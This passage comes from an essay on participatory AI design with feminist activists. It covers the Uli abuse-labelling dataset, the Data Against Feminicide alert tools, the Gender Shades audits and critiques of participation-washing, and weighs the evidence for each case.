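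The team next put the activists in pairs, had each pair label a hundred posts, and asked them to discuss every disagreement. Some had misread the guide. Others had imagined different situations, because the posts came without context and the team had removed the account names. "Nobody asked for your opinion", to take an invented example, may be ordinary rudeness between two men and something worse as the fiftieth reply to a woman journalist. So the team split the question about abuse, which left three:

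- Would the post be gendered abuse even if its target were not a person of a marginalised gender or sexuality?
- Would it be gendered abuse if its target were such a person?
- Does it use explicit or aggressive language?

The question about any target picks out openly misogynistic posts, such as a claim that women are unfit for public life. The question about a marginalised target is broader, because the activists held that any hate speech aimed at such a person is gendered abuse. (The published list of definitions seems to swap the explanations of these two questions. The labels fit the account given here, since labellers said "no" to the narrow question and "yes" to the broad one nearly six times as often as the reverse.)

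Sixteen of the original twenty labellers, all women or LGBTQIA+ people, stayed to the end. They labelled between 7,600 and 7,900 posts in each of Hindi, Tamil and Indian English, which some activists had asked the team to treat as a separate language. Arora and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when labellers always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. They scored models with macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing abuse and flagging harmless posts.

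| Question | Agreement: Hindi, Tamil, English | Better model's score: Hindi, Tamil, English |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse whoever the target is | 0.40, 0.49, 0.40 | 0.74, 0.82, 0.77 |
| Abuse if the target is of a marginalised gender or sexuality | 0.31, 0.41, 0.26 | 0.73, 0.85, 0.70 |
| Explicit or aggressive | 0.50, 0.72, 0.35 | 0.81, 0.90, 0.74 |

Agreement between labellers was low, even among people who had worked on the same cause for years. Arora and colleagues published each labeller's answers, identified by a code, rather than a single majority label for each post. Later developers can therefore see where labellers differed, but only for about one post in five, because only one person labelled each of the others. The team still used majority votes to test its models, though it says it wants to find alternatives.

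The scores don't show that activists' labels make a better tool, because nobody had ordinary data workers label the same posts. The best evidence on that point is Zeerak Waseem's earlier study of English tweets, which Arora and colleagues cite. In that study, programs trained on feminist activists' labels did better than programs trained on amateurs' labels. The dataset paper also does not measure whether people who use Uli see less abuse.

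Arora and colleagues paid the labellers according to how many posts they labelled and gave them unusual credit, naming all of them as co-authors except one who asked for anonymity. The team published the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with acknowledgement, including companies that have had no contact with Indian activists. The labellers helped decide what counts as abuse, but they cannot refuse a particular use of their labels.

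Unlike Uli, a Māori project in New Zealand restricted access to its data. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) reports that volunteers recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018, enough to build speech recognition. They then kept the data from outside companies and insisted that any technology made from it must primarily benefit Māori. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* defends a similar principle, that people should govern how others come to know them. The policy has a drawback too, because outside researchers can't simply download the data, whereas a researcher working on Tamil, with little other data to draw on, can download Uli's.

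### Data Against Feminicide

Feminicide is the killing of women for reasons related to their gender. Many activists prefer the word to "homicide" because it also points to the state's part in letting such killings go unchecked. Official figures are often poor, so activists keep their own records, mainly by reading news reports of violent deaths and copying the details into spreadsheets.

Data Against Feminicide, a project run by researchers and activists in several countries, built two tools for activists who document feminicides. One marks names, dates and places in an online article. The other searches the news and emails likely cases to activists. The aim is to reduce the work, including its emotional burden, without replacing the people who do it, according to *Data activism against feminicide*, a Queen Mary University of London brief from the project.

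Activists helped define the category and design the system. Dogan (2022) reports in *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* that the team interviewed ten activist groups and then worked mainly with two. One of the two supplied a search query from its own work and helped label the resulting articles as relevant or irrelevant to train the model. Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues explain in *News as Data for Activists* that the model scores each new article for relevance, and the system drops those that score below a threshold, normally 0.75. The system then groups reports of the same killing, a feature the team added because activists had found it exhausting to read about one death many times.

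Bhargava and colleagues report that 26 groups had set up searches that together took in about 100,000 stories a day. Roughly 15,000 stories a day matched the searches of Women Count USA, which records killings across the United States, and the model forwarded 0.94 percent of them, or about 140. Dawn Wilcox, who works on that record, reported finding 38 cases in one week from sources she had never seen. Her report is not a controlled comparison, but cases newly added to her list are fairly direct evidence that the tool helped.

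The tools did not help everyone. Seven groups tried them for eight weeks in spring 2021. The three Latin American groups and one of the four American groups tracked all killings of women in their area. The other three American groups tracked killings of Black women, killings of Black women by police, and missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls. Each week the groups rated, from 1 to 5, whether the tools had made their work easier or less taxing.

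| Group's focus | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women killed by police | 2.75 |
| Killings of Black women | 2.83 |
| All killings of women (four groups) | 3.86 |

A rating below 3 means that, on average, the group disagreed that the tools had helped. Some weeks these three groups received no relevant articles, and at other times they had to sort through so many irrelevant ones that they lost time using the alerts. Each average comes from a single group, but the groups' complaints are consistent with the ratings.

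Dogan suggests several causes. The English training articles may have included too few about Black and Indigenous women, the search query may have missed such articles, and journalists write about these victims differently or not at all. Bhargava and colleagues add that reports often omit a victim's race and misgender trans victims, so the model had no relevant words to use. Some Black and Indigenous news outlets publish only on Facebook, by text message or as PDF files, which the system did not collect.

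Dogan concludes that participatory methods cannot fully prevent failures of this kind. That seems right, because activists can say what makes an article relevant but can't supply articles that nobody wrote. Working closely with the groups did help the team learn of the failure within weeks, since it was asking them every week.

The team then built new datasets and models with the groups concerned. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (2022) presents this work as an example of designing with activists from the start instead of correcting a flawed system later. For police killings, one model now identifies articles about police violence in general, and a second, trained only on such articles, picks out those about the killings of women. In early checks, the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant articles than the general one.

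The universities kept control of the system, which runs on the research team's servers. When a news archive it depended on broke down in late 2021, the system delivered nothing for more than three months, and many users stopped using it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that ownership and responsibility are unsettled.

### Workshops on how newspapers report killings

Members of the same project have since asked whether software could help journalists report such killings better, for instance by flagging sentences that blame the victim. *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026) describes the workshops in which activists, journalists and researchers developed labels for good and bad reporting. Seventy-nine people from 35 countries took part between December 2024 and October 2025.

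The research team drafted a list of categories from published guidelines for journalists, and participants changed it. They added the passive constructions that Spanish-language reports often use to excuse a killer, and they had the team extend the labelling to photographs. When the facilitators showed articles they had already labelled, participants found faults the facilitators had missed, six in one case.

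The team had hoped for one list that would serve every country. The opening workshop, held in three languages with 50 participants, showed why this was unlikely to work. The draft gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language. In Spanish this became *crimen pasional*, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill their partners. Participants also disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime, because legal practice differs between countries.

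Gao and colleagues responded by holding separate workshops in Spanish and English, with small groups from the same country or region. They call the result *tactical consensus*, a practical agreement that people negotiate for a particular context, consistent enough for a computer to use. In one Spanish-speaking group, a discussion of the phrase "machete blows", which carries a stigma in the Caribbean, led to a wider category for details that mark a victim or killer as an outsider. The English workshop made less progress because its fourteen participants came from places as different as Nepal and Kenya.

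Consensus was easier to reach here than it would be in most companies. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, all the participants opposed violence against women and shared broadly feminist commitments. Including a newspaper owner or a defence lawyer might have made even a tactical consensus impossible.

Participants were not paid for the opening workshop, but received $60 for the next round, or $100 if they led a group. The 28 who then labelled articles individually received $40 each, plus $50 to $150 if they labelled five or more. The researchers set these sums without consulting participants, reasoning that tight budgets left participants little to influence. Participants are named in the acknowledgements but, unlike Uli's labellers, are not listed as authors. One of the six authors, Helena Suárez Val, has herself recorded killings of women in Uruguay for more than ten years.

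So far the project has produced categories, a dataset and a community, but no tool. Participants discussed whether to build one, and several feared that AI would make stories uniform or introduce errors. One participant hoped that the exercise would teach journalists enough to make a tool unnecessary.

### Gender Shades and the companies' response

The best-known case began when Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that face-tracking software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, audited three companies' programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a woman or a man. They published the results as *Gender Shades* in 2018.

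Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. A dermatologist made the final classification of skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru then reported errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men, which the companies had not done publicly.

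Microsoft's program was right 93.7 percent of the time overall. It misclassified 20.8 percent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Across the three programs, darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the faces but accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the mistakes.

Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results came out, and reported their findings in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). By that August, all three companies had released new versions. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named.

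| Company | Errors on darker-skinned women, first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The two newcomers, Amazon and Kairos, performed roughly as the others had in the first audit, which suggests that public criticism caused most of the improvement, rather than general progress in the field. But nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos earlier, so they may have been improving too. The second audit also used the same photographs as the first, so the companies audited the first time knew what sort of pictures to prepare for and may have improved less on others. Amazon disputed its result, and a group of AI researchers publicly defended the audit.

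Buolamwini and Gebru therefore defined the failure but not the task. They kept the companies' two categories, woman and man, though they objected that these leave some people out. More varied training photographs could reduce the errors without anyone asking whether a computer should guess a person's gender. Obtaining such photographs also caused trouble. In 2019 IBM released a collection of about a million faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr, meant to make research on faces fairer, and NBC News found that people in the pictures had not known they were in it.

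Google later removed "man" and "woman" from its image-labelling service, in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would stop offering tools that infer gender, age and emotion from faces. In June 2020, during protests against police violence, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling it to American police. Many others had campaigned for these steps, so the audit was one cause among several.

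The audit had improved the products it named, but the researchers had no authority over the rest of the market. Police kept using other suppliers' programs to match suspects' photographs against databases, a different task from guessing gender. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, a Black woman who was eight months pregnant, after a false match.

Both women received wide credit, but that did not protect Gebru's position at Google. In December 2020 she lost her job as co-leader of the company's AI ethics team after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said she had resigned, and she said Google had fired her.

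### Participation that changes nothing

These cases had real effects, but organisations also use "participation" as a selling point. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents people's involvement as shared power when it is not. They distinguish participation as work, such as labelling images; as consultation, such as a one-day workshop; and as justice, a long partnership on equal terms.

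Sloane and colleagues' main argument is that good participation conflicts with how software companies make money. A software company profits by selling one product in many places at little extra cost, but good participation has to start again in each place because people there know and want different things. A company that consults users in one city and then sells the product in forty countries therefore applies the judgement of a few people far beyond the setting they know. The feminicide workshops, where the single list of categories broke down, support this argument. Sloane and colleagues also doubt that products made under commercial pressure can ever be truly just.

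Birhane and colleagues give a hopeful example in Masakhane, a network of over 400 people from more than 20 countries who work on translation for African languages. Members choose their own roles, set agendas by vote and judge the translations themselves. One of its projects produced tests for translating English into 39 languages. Participation can grow if each community does its own part of the work. But they also note that a company with more computers may profit from such data while the speakers get little, and that consulting people is no substitute for laws made by democratic governments.

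In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers about AI projects that used participatory methods, and interviewed 12 of the researchers, to find out how much power participants usually have. They placed each project on a four-step scale: consulting people, including them in discussion, collaborating with them, and letting them own the process.

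| What happened | Projects, of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants influenced the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose who took part | 74 |
| Researchers returned to the same people more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model itself, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
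| Participants could decide against using AI | 0 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Delgado and colleagues included only papers that described the design of an AI system. A project whose participants had persuaded the researchers not to use AI would not have been in the sample. This selection does not explain the figures for purpose and model, which were low even though the researchers had made a deliberate effort to involve people.

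The interviews suggest why. Managers had already set targets, grants ran out, and universities rewarded quick publication. Some researchers used stand-ins, such as a company's own employees speaking for the groups they came from, which is the habit Táíwò criticises. Others trained a model on people's stated preferences and used it to cast votes on their behalf. In one project, people's priorities shifted during the exercise, partly because answering the questions made them think about others' needs.

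One interviewee defended a two-hour session as better than nothing, which is often true if the developers act on what they hear. Delgado and colleagues answer that a brief session can also be worse than nothing if it lets a company claim approval or replaces a fuller one. They argue that researchers should say how much power they are offering, not that every project should belong to its participants.

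### The work of explaining

Asking women for their knowledge can itself be unfair. In "Epistemic Exploitation" (2016), the philosopher Nora Berenstain describes what happens when privileged people press marginalised people to educate them about their own oppression. The work is tiring, usually unpaid and unrecognised, and takes time from what the person doing it would rather do. She looks hostile if she refuses, which may seem to confirm a prejudice, and listeners often doubt her answer and ask for proof if she agrees.

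A woman on an AI team may find that her colleagues bring her every question about women users, and that answering them adds to her workload but does not count in her yearly review. Hiring more women to explain women's lives to everyone else would put more women in the same position.

Berenstain objects to the pressure to answer, the missing reward and the reflexive doubt, and a team can remove all three and still learn by asking questions. It can read what women have already published and use a procedure such as GenderMag, which lets men look for some of the faults themselves. When it does need a woman's experience, it can pay for her time and let her decline.

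Gao and colleagues tried to meet these conditions. They paid most participants to avoid depending on activists' goodwill, and they let people choose how much to do. Of the roughly 45 people who came to the later workshops, 28 went on to label articles, but the others had participated too. Reading about murdered women is hard, and Gao and colleagues conclude that more involvement is not always better.

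### Telling contribution from consultation

Three questions, adapted from Delgado and colleagues' scale, separate the two fairly well:

1. Can anyone name a decision about the system's purpose, categories or tests that came out differently because of what a participant said?
2. When the team rejected a suggestion, did it owe the participant a reason?
3. Could participants have stopped the project, or taken back what they gave?

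A "yes" to the question about decisions means a woman was a knowledge contributor, at least for that decision, even if she spent only an hour on the project. A "yes" about reasons suggests her colleagues treated her as a peer, and a "yes" about stopping means she had some control. Credit and pay are not on the list because a company can be generous with both without changing anything.

| Project | A decision that participants changed | What they could stop |
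|---|---|---|
| Uli | One question about abuse became two | Their own labelling, but not later uses of the published labels |
| Feminicide alerts | The system groups reports of the same killing | Their own use of the alerts, but not how the universities run them |
| Reporting workshops | Photographs and new categories entered the scheme | Perhaps the tool, since the team has not committed itself to building one |
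| Gender Shades | Companies corrected errors that overall scores had hidden | Nothing directly, since the auditors had no role in the companies |

The table has no column for reasons because published reports seldom mention the suggestions a team turned down. A reader applying the test to a company's "co-designed" product should ask about those suggestions first.

### What success stories leave out

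Uli and the feminicide tools concern violence against women and people of other marginalised genders, and Gender Shades concerns errors that mainly affected dark-skinned women. In each project, the people who defined the problem knew it first-hand. These cases are good evidence that such people can change what a system measures, but they offer little evidence of what women would change in other kinds of systems, such as software that routes lorries.

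None of the three projects had a comparison group, either. No one built a second Uli with labels from a general labelling company, or gave the feminicide groups an alert system designed without them. The closest thing to a comparison group is the two companies that the first face audit left out, but comparing against them tests the effect of public criticism, not of participation.

The people who run a project usually write its report. Dogan's account is valuable because it records a failure, with ratings, from inside a project that had done most of what the critics ask for. But that team stayed, found money and built new models, so it had something to publish. When a grant ends after one workshop and the participants hear nothing more, the project may go unreported because nobody is left to write about it.

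Sloane and colleagues propose a searchable database of design failures, especially failures of participation. This would help, but it would include only the failures that someone chose to report. Medicine had a similar problem with unpublished drug trials and addressed it by registering each trial before the results were known. If AI projects that promise participation were also registered at the start, with a list of the decisions participants could change, anyone could later check how many kept the promise.
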